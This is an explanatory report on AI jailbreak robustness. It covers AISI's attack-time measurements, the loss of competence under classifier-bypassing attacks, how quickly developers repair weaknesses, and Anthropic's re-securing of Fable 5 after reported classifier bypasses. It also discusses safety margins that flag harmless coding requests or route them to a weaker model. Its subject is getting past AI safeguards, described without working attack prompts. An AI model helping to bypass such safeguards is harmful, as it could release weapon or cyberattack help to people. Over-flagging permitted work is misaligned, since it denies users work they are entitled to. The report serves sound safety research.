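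AISI measures progress by how long an attack takes an expert. For biological misuse, that time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the two times as about ten minutes and seven hours. Davies, who works at AISI, also reports that biological misuse took five hours to unlock, while other harmful content took ten minutes. A likely reason is that developers have concentrated their safeguards on the most dangerous subjects. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, so developers can't expect more capable models to be safer without more work on safeguards.

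Attacks that get past a classifier may also make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on a set of graduate-level science questions, where Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%. Its accuracy fell to 49% with the first and 32% with the second. Guessing would score 25%, so the model retained about half of its accuracy above chance under the first attack and 15% under the second. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's competence.

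### How quickly a developer can repair it

If skilled attackers can eventually get past every classifier, how long each weakness stays open matters as much as how hard it is to find. Suppose attackers need 60 days on average to find a serious weakness, and the developer then takes 20 days to notice it and retrain the classifier. The system is vulnerable for 20 days in every 80, or 25% of the time. Doubling the time attackers need would cut this to 14%, while closing each weakness within two days would cut it to 3%.

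These invented figures assume that the developer eventually learns of the weakness. The 20 days start when an attacker discovers it, which may be long before anyone reports it. Fast repair also helps less when the harm is irreversible. For example, a developer can't take back weapon instructions that someone has already saved.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company repaired a deployed model's safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass them. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government restricted foreign access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July.

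The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this result covers the repair of one known weakness and isn't evidence of how well the classifier will handle the next. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic considered the original problem minor because weaker, widely available models could find the same software flaws. Access was suspended for most of the repair period, so the case doesn't show how much harm attackers could do while a developer repairs a system still in use.

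Maintenance also makes old test results harder to interpret. When developers add known attacks to the training data, scores on those attacks improve even if new ones are no harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting and recommend regular human red-teaming.

Developers can also prepare for unknown attacks by blocking requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Flagged requests went to a weaker model instead of being refused. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, fewer than 5% of sessions had at least one such switch. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, but it shows that a low refusal rate on one model doesn't necessarily carry over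 to the next.

The loss in performance again depended on the subject. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on the same graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when its safeguards intervened, a retained competence of about 45%. On a broader set of agent tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 22.0% overall, including those that went to the weaker model.

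In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a more lenient boundary.

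The September system card reports that the next model, Fable 5.1, has a wider safety margin for cybersecurity but fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. It also reports no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, the top level of a draft scale that Anthropic proposed for deciding which weaknesses to repair first. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, so the same weakness can become less serious as public tools improve.
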